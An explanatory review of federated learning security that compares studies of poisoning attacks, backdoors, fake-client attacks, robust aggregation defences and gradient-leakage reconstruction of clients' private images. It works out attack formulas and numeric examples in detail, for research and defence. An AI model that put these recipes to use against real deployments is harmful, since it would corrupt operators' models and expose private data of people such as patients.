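The evidence for simple defences is better. In norm-bounding, the server sets a maximum length τ and shrinks any longer update to fit:

shortened update = update · τ / ‖update‖

If nine clients send 1 and one sends −19, norm-bounding with a limit τ of 1.5 changes the −19 to −1.5. The mean is then 0.75 instead of −1, so the model moves in the right direction. Norm-bounding, MultiKrum and the trimmed mean all kept losses to 1 point or less within the practical ranges. In most settings they did so even when 1 per cent of clients were malicious. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, with 0.1 per cent of clients poisoning their updates, the loss was less than 5 points with norm-bounding and zero with the other two.

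Norm-bounding also takes much less computation than MultiKrum. For a round of 5,000 clients, it checks the lengths of 5,000 updates, whereas MultiKrum compares about 12.5 million pairs of updates. A simple limit on how many examples each client may contribute also hinders data poisoning, because the label-flipping attack relies on large amounts of data.

In 2025, Khan, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues ran a larger test with about 300,000 users of the programming site Stack Overflow as clients. The Fang attack did significant damage when 20 per cent of the clients, about 60,000, were malicious. Below 2 per cent, it had no effect even on the plain mean. In 2022, the plain mean had lost accuracy at 0.01 per cent, so results from one dataset and training method may not hold for another.

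### Ten hospitals

If one hospital in a federation of ten is dishonest, 10% of the members are malicious, which is a thousand times the 0.01% ceiling for model poisoning. Random sampling offers no protection because every member takes part in every round.

Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that model poisoning is impractical here for other reasons. The members have signed contracts and maintain their software professionally, and an outsider would have to stay inside a hospital's systems throughout training. This argument is sensible for outsiders, but a dishonest member doesn't need to break in. A contract deters such a member only if the others can find out what it did, and they may not be able to because the data are private.

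The paper tested data poisoning with 50 organisations, and the attacks had a negligible effect. The attackers were individual users, such as bank customers, who gave false data to an honest organisation. In one version they were concentrated in a few organisations, and the many unaffected ones outweighed them. A group of ten hospitals would dilute a bad member's influence much less than a group of 50 organisations does. Khan and colleagues explicitly decline to call the cross-silo setting impractical, and recommend testing defences on both small and large systems.

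### Fake clients

An attacker may not need to compromise real devices. *MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) points out that free software can emulate many Android phones on one computer. In its experiments, adding 10 per cent fake clients cut accuracy on Purchase by 32 per cent under the trimmed mean, even though the server knew how many values to trim.

Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, compared the costs. They assumed that a hijacked device costs $1 and that one in a hundred runs the target app, so a compromised client with real data costs $100. They also tested a hybrid attack, which uses data from a few compromised clients to generate artificial data for many fake ones. With 1,000 original CIFAR10 clients, the median as the aggregation rule and about 20 per cent of clients malicious, they found:

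| Compromised clients | Fake clients | Assumed cost | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | $20,000 | 10.6% |
| 5 | 244 | $500 | 11.5% |
| 1 | 249 | $250 | 13.3% |
| 0 | 251 | $251 | 32.8% |

Random guessing among ten classes would score 10 per cent, so one compromised client and 249 fake ones did almost as much damage as 200 compromised clients, at about an eightieth of the cost. The prices are assumptions, but even large changes in them would not alter the ranking.

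An attacker still needs more fakes in a larger system. To make up 20 per cent of a system with ten million genuine devices, an attacker would need 2.5 million, and an operator should notice that many new registrations. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems can keep fake clients out, and argue that a provider that can't should fix its identity checks before it deploys federated learning. Their low fractions therefore apply only to operators with good admission checks. Mozaffari and colleagues think that Gboard and Siri have adequate protection but that apps built on third-party code may not.

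Cameras, routers and other connected devices are a harder case. Dang and colleagues note that many receive few security updates and that an attacker may have physical access to them. Some send their model updates through a gateway that combines updates from several devices, so an attacker who controls the gateway can alter the whole group's contribution. *XFED* (2026) argues that silent malware is a more realistic way to gain a large share of a system than fake clients. Its attack doesn't require the infected devices to communicate with one another, so a defender can't rely on detecting communication between them.

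Training that accepts any machine on the internet has no admission check. Even in Dolatabadi and colleagues' largest pipeline, one malicious worker would be 0.57 per cent of the 176 workers. The malicious fraction is also a poor guide to the damage in a pipeline, because no averaging dilutes what a malicious worker sends.

### Should security depend on the attacker's budget?

Cao and Gong object to the realist argument because security concerns the worst case. They argue that a single compromised client can do serious damage if the server selects it near the end of training, but concede that this is unlikely when few clients are malicious.

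The chance of drawing a malicious client near the end of training may not be very small. If each round draws 300 clients and 0.01 per cent of all clients are malicious, the chance that at least one malicious client appears in the last ten rounds is 26 per cent. With 50 clients per round, as in the FEMNIST experiments, it is 5 per cent. Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that drawing more clients per round made model poisoning more effective against the plain mean, though not against robust rules. An operator can limit this risk by testing the final model and going back to an earlier one if accuracy has collapsed, but a backdoor could pass that test because it leaves ordinary accuracy intact.

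Operators have to consider the attacker's budget because defences cost money and can reduce accuracy. In the 2022 comparison on CIFAR10 without an attack, Krum reached 46.9 per cent accuracy, against 86.6 for the plain mean. A phone company that chose Krum would lose about 40 percentage points of accuracy to guard against an unlikely attack by millions of compromised devices. Norm-bounding matched the plain mean's accuracy in that comparison and costs little to run, so an operator can justify it without knowing the attacker's budget.

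### Deployed systems in 2025 and 2026

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists nine industrial platforms for building or simulating federated systems. All nine offer FedAvg, but only two, from IBM and Alibaba, list a robust aggregation rule such as Krum. Five don't offer secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server. The list suggests that many systems still use the plain mean, the rule for which the 2022 evidence was weakest. It doesn't establish what runs in production, because operators may add their own protections.

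Chen and colleagues also judge attacks by what deployed systems allow, but they consider 1 to 10 per cent malicious clients practical, which is 100 to 1,000 times the earlier ceiling for model poisoning. They also argue that random selection makes sustained attacks almost impossible. If the server draws 10 of 100 clients per round, the chance of selecting the same client in five consecutive rounds is 0.1⁵, or 0.001 per cent. But an attacker with ten clients needs only one of them to be selected each round. The chance of that is 67 per cent per round and about 13 per cent for five rounds in a row, so such runs would occur many times during training.

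Their experiments tested only backdoors, using 100 clients with uneven data, processing power and connections. Several attacks that looked reliable under ideal conditions became erratic. On Texas100, a set of tabular data, one attack remained effective while three others did poorly. On Purchase100, another worked well at one fraction of malicious clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at that same fraction, which would alert the operator. Several attacks still succeeded on photographs, film reviews and news articles. The reassuring 2022 results therefore don't extend to backdoors, and Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves note that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite leading defences.

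A low fraction of malicious clients does not protect privacy either, since a curious server can attempt gradient leakage without any malicious clients. Chen and colleagues leave privacy attacks to future work.

Neither they nor Mozaffari and colleagues measured how operators check new clients, although much of the disagreement depends on this. A news search for "federated learning deployment attack poisoning incident 2026" returned no report of an attack on a deployed federated system. One search is weak evidence, and even a thorough one might miss successful attacks. As Shejwalkar and colleagues note, a provider whose model reaches 80 per cent accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85 without an attack.

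## How much knowledge adds to a poisoning attack

Whether a real attacker could learn honest clients' updates or the aggregation rule matters only if knowing them makes the attack more damaging. In *Trusted AI in Multi-agent Systems*, Ma and colleagues divide attackers into those with full, partial and no knowledge, and claim that attack performance "decreases drastically" as knowledge decreases. Experiments support this claim for some combinations of aggregation rule and data and contradict it for others.

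### Where the claim comes from

*Covert Model Poisoning Against Federated Learning* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a targeted attack that can, for example, make a model read a handwritten 9 as an 8. The full-knowledge attacker has every client's data and local model and knows the aggregation rule. The partial-knowledge attacker knows the rule but has only its own clients' data and models. The "no-knowledge" attacker differs from the partial-knowledge one only in not knowing the rule, and it still receives the shared model in every round.

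Each step down in the attacker's knowledge removes a different kind of information, so the three levels don't form a single scale. An attacker with partial knowledge doesn't know the honest clients' updates, and an attacker with no knowledge doesn't know the aggregation rule either. An attack could depend heavily on one of these and hardly at all on the other.

Wei and colleagues report an attack success rate of about 90 per cent for their main attack and 76 per cent for the version that doesn't know the aggregation rule. The loss is clear but not drastic, partly because the second version adjusts by trial and error. After each round it measures the distance between its crafted model and the new shared model, then makes its next update more harmful if the two are close and less harmful if they are far apart. This feedback is clearest under Krum, which adopts one client's update whole, so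 a successful attacker gets its own model back.

In another cited work, the attacker splits a backdoor trigger among several clients. Zhang and colleagues describe this attack as different from earlier ones in its tactics, not in how much the attacker knows.

### Hiding the honest updates

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, varied the attacker's view of honest clients while keeping the rest of the system fixed. They trained models with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, on non-IID data. The attacker tries to push every weight against the direction in which it would otherwise have moved. If w is the shared model without the attack, w′ the model with it, and s a list of +1s and −1s for weights that would rise or fall, it maximises

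sᵀ(w − w′)

The full-knowledge attacker sees every client's data and local model. The partial-knowledge attacker treats its own 20 clients' uncorrupted models as a sample of the honest clients' models. Both attackers know the aggregation rule. Each cell below gives the percentage of test examples that the model got wrong without an attack, with partial knowledge, and with full knowledge, in that order.

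| Model and data | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | 14, 72, 80 | 12, 23, 52 | 13, 19, 29 |
| Neural network, digits | 11, 75, 77 | 6, 14, 23 | 6, 28, 32 |
| Neural network, clothing | 16, 90, 91 | 10, 26, 28 | 9, 21, 29 |
| Neural network, tissue images | 29, 73, 81 | 17, 69, 69 | 17, 57, 63 |
| Neural network, breast cancer records | 3, 17, 17 | 2, 14, 15 | 3, 17, 18 |

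In 11 of the 15 comparisons, the partial-knowledge attacker caused at least 80 per cent as many extra errors as the full-knowledge attacker. It caused less than half as many in three comparisons, all on handwritten digits and none under Krum.

When the server uses a trimmed mean, the attacker needs to know which way each weight would have moved without the attack. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious, and the server drops the 20 highest and 20 lowest values for each weight. If all 20 malicious values are higher than every honest one, the server drops them along with the 20 lowest honest values, and the average of the remaining 60 is too high. Sending even higher values would make no difference, so the attacker only has to choose whether to send values above or below the honest ones.

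A partial-knowledge attacker estimates this direction from its own clients, then sends values three to four standard deviations from their mean. For the neural network on digits, it got the direction right for 76 per cent of the weights on average. It pushed the other 24 per cent the way training would have taken them, so its net push was about 52 per cent of the full-knowledge attacker's. It caused 47 per cent as many extra errors. Wrong guesses about direction could account for most of the difference, but errors needn't grow in proportion to the push, so the close match may be partly luck.

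Those guesses would be less accurate for an attacker with fewer clients. With 50 clients, 10 of them malicious, the share of correct directions fell to 72 per cent. Knowledge also mattered more when the server kept the best model from any round instead of the last one. For the neural network trained on digits with the median rule, the full-knowledge attacker still caused an error rate of 32 per cent, but the error rate caused by the partial-knowledge attacker fell from 28 to 11 per cent.

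Seeing the honest updates doesn't help an attacker who uses them poorly. Fang and colleagues also tested the Gaussian attack, which draws random values from a Gaussian distribution fitted to all the clients' models. The attack never raised the error of a logistic regression model that classified digits.

### Guessing the aggregation rule

An attacker that doesn't know the rule can assume one and hope that the attack carries over. Fang and colleagues tried this with partial knowledge and logistic regression on digits:

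| Attack designed for | Error under Krum | Under the trimmed mean | Under the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 14% | 12% | 13% |
| Krum | 70% | 15% | 18% |
| Trimmed mean | 14% | 25% | 20% |

When the attacker guessed the trimmed mean but the rule was Krum, the attack was useless. The trimmed-mean attack sends scattered values far from the honest ones, and Krum can always choose a different update. The Krum attack did work against the trimmed mean and the median, but weakly. Confusing the trimmed mean with the median makes no difference, because the attack is the same for both.

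These results are comparable with those for honest updates because the model and data are the same. Under Krum, seeing the honest updates raised the error by 8 percentage points (from 72% to 80%), while knowing the rule raised it by 56 (from 14% to 70%). Under the trimmed mean, seeing the honest updates added 29 points and knowing the rule added 10, so which kind of knowledge helps the attacker more depends on the aggregation rule.

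### Min-Max and Min-Sum

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), separated the two kinds of knowledge completely. They define four attackers:

| Name | Sees honest updates | Knows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| agr-updates | Yes | Yes |
| agr-only | No | Yes |
| updates-only | Yes | No |
| agnostic | No | No |

"AGR" is their abbreviation for the aggregation rule. All four attackers receive the shared model. They all start from ḡ, the mean of the honest updates, and send

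m = ḡ + γp

where p is a harmful direction and γ sets how far to go. An attacker that can't see honest updates computes ḡ from the clean data on its own devices.

An attacker that knows the aggregation rule runs it on its own machine to choose γ. It looks for the γ that moves the result furthest from ḡ for the trimmed mean, and for the largest γ at which m is still selected for Krum. The search starts with a large γ and a large step, then raises γ after a success and lowers it after a failure, halving the step each time.

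Without the rule, the attacker has no such test. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr reasoned that most robust rules reject updates far from the rest, so an update no more unusual than an honest one should pass. Their Min-Max attack uses the largest γ for which the malicious update's greatest distance from any honest update is no more than the greatest distance between two honest ones:

maxᵢ ‖m − gᵢ‖ ≤ maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖

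The Min-Sum attack limits the sum of the squared distances instead. This sum must not exceed the corresponding sum for the most outlying honest update:

Σᵢ ‖m − gᵢ‖² ≤ maxᵢ Σⱼ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖²

Suppose a model has two weights and three honest clients send (3, 4), (3, 0) and (3, −4). Their mean is (3, 0), and the attacker moves a distance γ from it in the opposite direction, (−1, 0). The two most distant honest updates are 8 apart. The malicious update is √(γ² + 16) from either of them, so Min-Max allows a γ of up to √48, or about 6.9, and the attacker sends roughly (−3.9, 0). Min-Sum sets a tighter limit. The squared distances from the malicious update to the honest ones add up to 3γ² + 32, and the largest such sum for an honest update is 80, so γ can be at most 4 and the attacker sends (−1, 0).

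In tests with 20 per cent malicious clients, seeing the honest updates helped, but the design of the attack mattered at least as much. These are the percentage points of accuracy lost on digits under Krum, when the attacker knew the rule:

| Attack | Honest updates visible | Honest updates hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Fang attack | 20.5 | 17.4 |
| Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attack on Krum | 33.9 | 24.1 |

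The newer attack did more damage when the attacker could not see the honest updates than the Fang attack did when the attacker could. On the Purchase dataset, it reduced accuracy under Krum to about 1 per cent, equivalent to random guessing, whether or not the attacker could see the honest updates.

For CIFAR10 with honest updates hidden, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr give the following losses:

| Attack | Knows the rule | Accuracy lost |
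|---|---|---|
| Fang attack | Yes | 11.8 points |
| Attack tailored to the rule | Yes | 45.6 points |
| A Little Is Enough | No | 30.0 points |
| Min-Max or Min-Sum | No | 44.5 points |

Knowing the rule added only 1.1 points to the best attack. The clearest evidence against a drastic fall is that the weakest of the four attackers did almost as much damage as one that knew the rule. A reader who saw only the Fang attack and Min-Max in the table might have concluded that knowledge made attacks less effective.

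The harmful direction p also has to suit the task. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tried the reversed mean, the reversed signs of the mean, and the negative standard deviation of each weight. Under Krum, an attack along the reversed mean ruined the Purchase model but made the digit classifier more accurate. An attacker therefore benefits from a realistic copy of the task to test directions on. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's four-way division of attacker knowledge does not include this.

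An attack's effect also depends on how data are distributed among the clients. In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's tests on digits, the Fang attack lowered accuracy under the trimmed mean by only 1.2 points, compared with 17 in Fang and colleagues' own neural network experiment. Both used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. But Shejwalkar and Houmansadr gave every client data from the same distribution, which keeps honest updates close together and leaves less room for an attack. The networks and training methods also differed, so the data distribution may not explain the whole gap.

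*FedReview*, a later paper on defences, raises a more basic doubt about Min-Max and Min-Sum. According to *FedReview* (2024), the two attacks are ineffective in practical federated learning, even against a server with no defence. With the reversed mean as the direction, the malicious update is just −λ times the honest mean, where

λ = γ / ‖ḡ‖ − 1

In the two-weight example, Min-Sum has a λ of 4/3 − 1 = 1/3. If a fifth of the clients are malicious, a plain mean changes direction only when λ exceeds 4, so the attack would slow training but not reverse it. Longer local training can weaken the attack further. If the honest mean grew to (10, 0) while the clients still differed by the same amounts, the Min-Sum update would be (6, 0), which helps training.

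Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's clients each sent one gradient per round, so their results don't show what happens when clients take many local steps. Not knowing the aggregation rule can also make an attack weaker than it needs to be. Min-Max keeps its update small enough to pass a distance check. A plain mean has no such check, so an attacker who knew the server used it could send a far larger update.

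### Knowing the rest of the defence

Fang and colleagues proposed a filter that a server can apply before its aggregation rule if it has some trusted examples (100 in their tests). For each update, the server computes the shared model with and without it, and compares the two models' losses on the trusted examples. It removes the updates that increase the loss most, then applies the aggregation rule to the rest.

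When this filter was applied before the trimmed mean, the attack designed for the trimmed mean left the error unchanged at 12 per cent, while the attack designed for Krum raised it to 18 per cent. An attacker that knew the aggregation rule but not the filter would probably have chosen the first attack.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr argue that an attacker who knows about the filter can defeat it by sending enormous updates. When the server makes its with-and-without comparison, the robust rule discards them in both cases. The loss hardly changes, so malicious and honest updates get nearly equal scores and some malicious ones pass the filter. In their tests, this reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing. But the argument seems to assume that the server averages the remaining updates. In Fang and colleagues' description, the server applies a robust rule to them, which should discard the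 enormous updates again.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's defence, divide-and-conquer, finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes those that lie furthest along it. For one of the two networks they tested on CIFAR10, the worst loss of accuracy fell from 36.8 points under earlier rules to 6.1 with this defence. They had designed the attack that caused the 6.1-point loss specifically against this defence, so knowing the defence still helped the attacker. On non-IID handwriting data from 3,400 people, the defence worked much better when the attacker couldn't see honest updates.

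Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of defences and note that most defence work assumes the attacker knows the aggregation rule. But about 40 per cent of the studies used simplistic attacks, such as label flipping, that make little or no use of that knowledge.

### Attacks that ignore honest clients

Some attackers don't estimate honest updates. In MPAF, the fake-client attack by Cao and Gong, the attacker picks a bad model w′ in advance. Each fake client sends λ(w′ − w), where w is the current shared model and λ is a large number. The attacker needs only the weights that the server sends to every client, yet the attack greatly reduced accuracy on the Purchase dataset when the server combined updates with the trimmed mean.

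Trimming doesn't remove the whole effect of a fake value. Suppose nine honest clients send 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, and one fake client sends −100. A server that trims one value from each end drops −100 and 0.9. The mean of the rest is 0.45, while the honest clients' mean is 0.5. The fake client causes this error without knowing any honest value, and the errors add up if it pushes the same way in every round.

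Xie and colleagues, who devised PoisonedFL, attribute the weakness of earlier attacks to malicious updates being consistent only within a round. An attack that opposes the direction of honest updates must change direction whenever they do, so its effects can cancel out across rounds. For example, 100 changes of size 1 to a weight would typically move it about 10 from where it started if their signs were random, but 100 if they all had the same sign. PoisonedFL keeps the malicious updates consistent across rounds, and it doesn't need honest clients' updates or data.

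Real data still help the attacker, but a small amount provides most of the benefit. In Mozaffari and colleagues' comparison of fake and compromised clients, data from the first compromised client increased the accuracy loss by about 20 points, and data from the other 199 together added less than 3.

The infected devices in *XFED* (2026) don't share what they know, unlike the malicious clients in most of the attacks above. Each device therefore knows less than the usual partial-knowledge attacker, who can see all the clients it controls.

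### Backdoors and the number of clients

When the server combines updates with a plain mean, the most useful number for a backdoor attacker to know may be n/η, the number of clients divided by the server's learning rate. Model replacement multiplies the attacker's update by n/η, which clients usually have to estimate.

A wrong estimate matters less if the attacker gets several attempts. Let e be the estimated factor divided by the true one. If honest updates are close to zero, each attempt multiplies the gap between the shared model and the attacker's target model by 1 − e. An attacker that thinks the factor is 10 when it is 20 has an e of 0.5 and closes half the gap in one round, 75 per cent in two and 87.5 per cent in three. If e is 2 or more, the shared model swings from one side of the target to the other and never settles. A low estimate is therefore safer for the attacker than a high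 one, at least if the attacker is a bank that takes part in every round.

Some classifications count the number of clients as a separate item of knowledge. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) covers systems in which each client adds noise to its own report. It distinguishes an attacker that knows the number of honest clients and their reports, one that knows only the number, and one that knows neither. An attacker that knows neither cannot estimate the loss over all clients, so it has to use the loss on the data of the clients it controls.

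Knowing n/η helps the attacker little against other aggregation rules. With 20 clients and η = 1, an attacker that wants to move a weight by 2 has to send 40. Norm-bounding with a limit τ of 1.5 reduces this to 1.5, so the weight moves by only 0.075. Knowing τ would then help the attacker more. Krum would probably reject the 40 as an outlier, and one client's value can't set the median, however large it is.

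Model replacement also tries to avoid detection during training. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the attacker minimises

α · (classification loss) + (1 − α) · (anomaly loss)

where the anomaly loss grows as the malicious model becomes more unusual, for example in the angle of its weights. Scaling the final update doesn't change its direction, so a server that checks only angles wouldn't notice the scaling, while one that checks lengths would.

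Edge-case backdoors, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2020, need less information about other clients. The attacker mislabels inputs that rarely occur in normal data. For a digit classifier, these might be digits from historical documents, written in styles missing from the ordinary training set. Honest clients have few such examples, so their updates do little to correct the error.

Wang and colleagues compare a client that only alters its data with clients that also alter the training. The data-only attacker runs the normal software and needs no knowledge of the weights or the aggregation rule. A stronger attacker uses projected gradient descent. If a training step moves its model more than a distance δ from the shared one, it pulls the model back to that distance. The update then passes norm-bounding if δ is no larger than the server's limit, which the attacker has to guess. The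 strongest attacker also scales the update, and so must guess n/η too, as in model replacement.

All three need some idea of which inputs honest clients lack. This knowledge is the basis of the attack, but Zhang and colleagues' five headings don't include it. In Neurotoxin, another backdoor attack they describe, the attacker studies the shared model to find weights that honest clients rarely change. The shared model thus gives every client some information about honest updates, even if the server keeps the individual updates secret.

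### Altering data or altering updates

An attacker's knowledge is separate from what it can change. Shejwalkar and colleagues use one optimisation problem for both data and model poisoning. The attacker looks for the update that moves the aggregate furthest from its honest value, but a data poisoner can search only among updates that normal training on some dataset would produce.

In some models, this restriction is no obstacle. Suppose a regression model predicts w·x, with an error of ½(wx − y)² on each example. The gradient is then (wx − y)·x. If w = 3, a client can produce a gradient of −19 from a single example with x = 1 and y = 22. Bareilles and colleagues refer to this kind of equivalence between data poisoning and gradient attacks.

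A data poisoner has less influence over the gradient when the model is a classifier. In logistic regression, the gradient for one example is (p − y)·x, where p is a probability and y is 0 or 1. If every pixel value x is between 0 and 1, every gradient value is between −1 and 1, whatever the label. A data poisoner therefore can't produce a value of −19, although a model poisoner can still send one.

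Robust rules narrow this difference, since they would discard the −19 anyway. The data poisoner must then produce a small, well-chosen update, which requires knowing the current weights. In the regression example, the label of 22 worked only because w was 3. Someone who feeds an app false data without seeing its model can't calculate such a label, but an attacker who can alter updates doesn't need to, so greater capability can replace knowledge.

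Fang and colleagues tested an advanced data poisoning attack that knew all the clients' training data. It ran for ten days on a graphics processor to make 240 poisoned digits for a training set of 6,000. When one machine trained on all the data, the error rose from 10 to 16 per cent. They then spread the 6,000 clean digits over 100 clients and the poisoned ones over 20 of these, and compared the result with their own attacks:

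| Rule | No attack | Poisoned data, full knowledge | Poisoned updates, partial knowledge | Poisoned updates, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10% | 15% | 54% | 69% |
| Krum | 23% | 25% | 85% | 89% |
| Trimmed mean | 12% | 13% | 27% | 32% |
| Median | 13% | 14% | 19% | 21% |

Under every rule, changing the attacker's capability made more difference than changing its knowledge. The comparison puts data poisoning at a disadvantage, because each malicious client had only about 12 poisoned digits alongside about 60 clean ones. Flipping every label on the malicious clients did more damage in some of the other tests. On tissue images, it raised the error from 29 to 43 per cent under Krum and from 17 to 37 per cent under the trimmed mean, but had no effect under the median.

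### What matters under each defence

The claim that attacks weaken drastically with less knowledge is too general. The item that matters depends on how the server combines and checks updates:

| Defence | Most useful knowledge | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | n/η, for a backdoor that replaces the model | Calculation |
| Norm-bounding | The length limit τ | Calculation |
| Krum | The rule, for the Fang attack | 56 points of error, against 8 for honest updates |
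| Trimmed mean | The direction in which honest clients would move each weight | 29 points on digits, but 0 to 2 on the other three datasets |
| Loss-based filter | The filter itself | An attack designed only for the rule had no effect |

The figure for Krum comes from the Fang attack, which does badly when the attacker guesses the wrong aggregation rule. Min-Max was designed for an attacker who doesn't know the rule, and on CIFAR10 both it and Min-Sum were almost as effective without that knowledge. Keeping the rule secret may therefore stop the Fang attack, but it isn't a reliable defence against attacks that don't depend on knowing the rule.

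## How much private data shared updates reveal in different neural networks

An attacker needs both a client's update and the weights at which the client computed it to recover the client's data. The attacker's success depends mostly on the type of network and on how many examples the client combined in the update.

### Why a gradient contains the data

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias, giving z = w·x + b. Let c be the rate at which the model's error changes as z changes. A small increase in the weight wₖ raises z by xₖ times that amount, while the same increase in b raises z by the amount itself. The two gradients are therefore

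gradient for wₖ = c · xₖ

gradient for b = c

and dividing the first by the second gives xₖ. The attacker doesn't need to know c, because it cancels. *SSGD* (2020) sets out this calculation for a single neuron, following earlier work by Phong and colleagues.

Suppose a model has one neuron with two weights of 1 and a bias of 0, and its error is (z − y)², where z is the output and y is the correct answer. An image with two pixels, 0.2 and 0.8, gives z = 1. If y is 2, the derivative of the error with respect to z is c = 2 · (1 − 2) = −2, and the client sends gradients of −0.4 and −1.6 for the weights and −2 for the bias. The attacker divides the weight gradients by the bias gradient to recover the pixels, 0.2 and 0.8. It can then calculate z and solve for the label, y.

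*Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) proved that the same division works for any fully connected layer, in which every neuron receives every input, anywhere in the network. The only condition is that c is nonzero for at least one neuron. If all the earlier layers are also fully connected, the attacker can recover the original input. Most image networks start with convolutional layers, so the division yields only the features that enter the final fully connected layers.

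The calculation no longer recovers an image when the client averages gradients over a batch. Suppose the client also has an image with pixels 0.9 and 0.1, for which z is again 1 but the correct answer is −1. Its c is 4, so its gradients are 3.6, 0.4 and 4. The client sends the averages, which are 1.6, −0.6 and 1, and dividing the first two by the third gives 1.6 and −0.6. This is twice the second image minus the first. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the attacker can tell that the result is a mixture, but not which images went into it.

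### Separating the images in a batch

Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero when its input is negative. An image that makes a neuron output zero adds nothing to that neuron's gradient. If only one image in the batch activates a neuron, dividing the neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient returns that image exactly, however large the batch.

An image that is an average of others in the batch can never be the only one to activate a neuron. Its z is the average of theirs, so whenever its z is positive, at least one of theirs is too. Earlier attacks could therefore recover only images on the edge of the batch. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi get past this limit by subtracting each image's contribution once they have found the image. Suppose the averages 1.6, −0.6 and 1 belong to one neuron in a larger layer, and another neuron responds only to the first image.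 The attacker recovers that image, 0.2 and 0.8, from the second neuron. It then runs the image through its own copy of the model and finds that the image contributed −0.2, −0.8 and −1 to the first neuron's averages. Subtracting these leaves 1.8, 0.2 and 2, and dividing the first two numbers by the third gives the second image, 0.9 and 0.1.

The attacker needs the image's label to calculate the contribution, so it tries every class and keeps the one that reproduces the observed bias gradient. If no class does, the candidate is a mixture and the attacker discards it. This test lets the attacker check its results without seeing the original data.

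The share of a batch that this attack recovered from an unaltered model varied widely between datasets:

| Dataset | 64 examples | 128 examples | 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR10 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| HARUS (phone motion sensors) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

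Of the eight datasets, only CIFAR-100 and ImageNet reached 94 per cent at a batch size of 128. Every test used a two-layer network with random starting weights and a single FedSGD round, so the results don't cover leakage from a partly trained model or from FedAvg.

The risk also varies within a batch. From one batch of 256 images, the attack recovered 61 before it stalled. Most of these were unusual, such as very dark pictures, and activated neurons that ordinary images did not. If the same is true of medical records, patients with rare conditions would be the most exposed.

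A convolutional layer is harder to invert because it applies the same few weights to every patch of an image and sums the gradients from all the patches, so even a single image behaves like a batch.

### Reconstructing images by matching gradients

For such networks, attackers can use gradient matching. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, start with a random image x′ and label y′ and adjust both to minimise

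‖∇W(x′, y′) − ∇W‖²

where ∇W is the client's gradient and ∇W(x′, y′) the gradient of the invented data. They recovered almost exact copies of digits, small photographs and faces. To make the search work, they replaced ReLU with a smoother function and removed strides, the jumps by which a convolutional layer skips positions.

An attacker can often read the label directly from the gradient instead of searching for it. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) showed that this works for any model trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The gradient for each class's score is the predicted probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is correct. If the predictions are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 and the third class is correct, the gradients are 0.2, 0.7 and −0.9, and the only negative number marks the label.

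Geiping and colleagues changed the objective to

1 − cos(∇W(x′, y′), ∇W) + α · TV(x′)

The cosine compares only the directions of the two gradients, and total variation (TV) penalises large differences between neighbouring pixels. Direction is more useful in a trained network, where gradients are small because the model makes few errors. The table compares both methods on CIFAR10 images by peak signal-to-noise ratio. A ratio of 10 decibels means an average squared error of 0.1 per pixel, and 20 decibels means 0.01.

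| Network | Squared distance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Small smooth network, untrained | 46.3 | 18.0 |
| Small smooth network, trained | 13.2 | 18.1 |
| ResNet (a deeper network with ReLU), untrained | 10.3 | 19.8 |
| ResNet, trained | 6.9 | 14.0 |

Zhu and colleagues wrote that their attack can happen at any time during training, but they tested it only on random weights. The table suggests that the attack depended heavily on the weights being random.

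### Which image attacks survive realistic training

In their 2025 review, Du and colleagues assumed an honest-but-curious server and tested leading attacks on images under conditions closer to real training. They found the attacks fragile.

The stage of training made a large difference. In one study, attacks on nine networks throughout 100 rounds of FedAvg on CIFAR10 reconstructed images only in the early rounds. For VGG-11, an ordinary convolutional network, reconstruction failed after about 15 rounds. Geiping and colleagues recovered recognisable photographs from a fully trained network with 152 layers, but they used gradients of single images whose labels the attacker knew. Even then, results depended on the picture: two photographs of fish came out clearly, while one of a black swan revealed almost nothing.

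Larger batches and larger pictures also protect the data. Du and colleagues found that attacks worked well at resolutions below about 64 × 64 pixels and batch sizes below about 30. They also prove that if a batch contains more numbers than the model has weights, some other batch produces the same gradient. A batch of 64 colour images at 128 × 128 pixels contains about 3.1 million numbers, so the gradient of a model with fewer weights can't determine the images uniquely. In practice, attacks fail well before this limit. But large batches don't protect every image equally. Geiping and colleagues averaged the gradients of 100 images. Most reconstructions were unrecognisable, but a few clearly showed the original object.

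Studies seem to disagree on whether more local training steps make private images harder to reconstruct. Geiping and colleagues found that 100 steps on one image did not hinder reconstruction. Du and colleagues used batches of four or eight images, and their attacks failed after four steps. They measured failure by LPIPS, a score for how different two pictures look, and treated reconstructions scoring above 0.1 as unrecognisable. On CIFAR10, the score for one attack rose from 0.019 after one step to 0.150 after four and 0.252 after eight.

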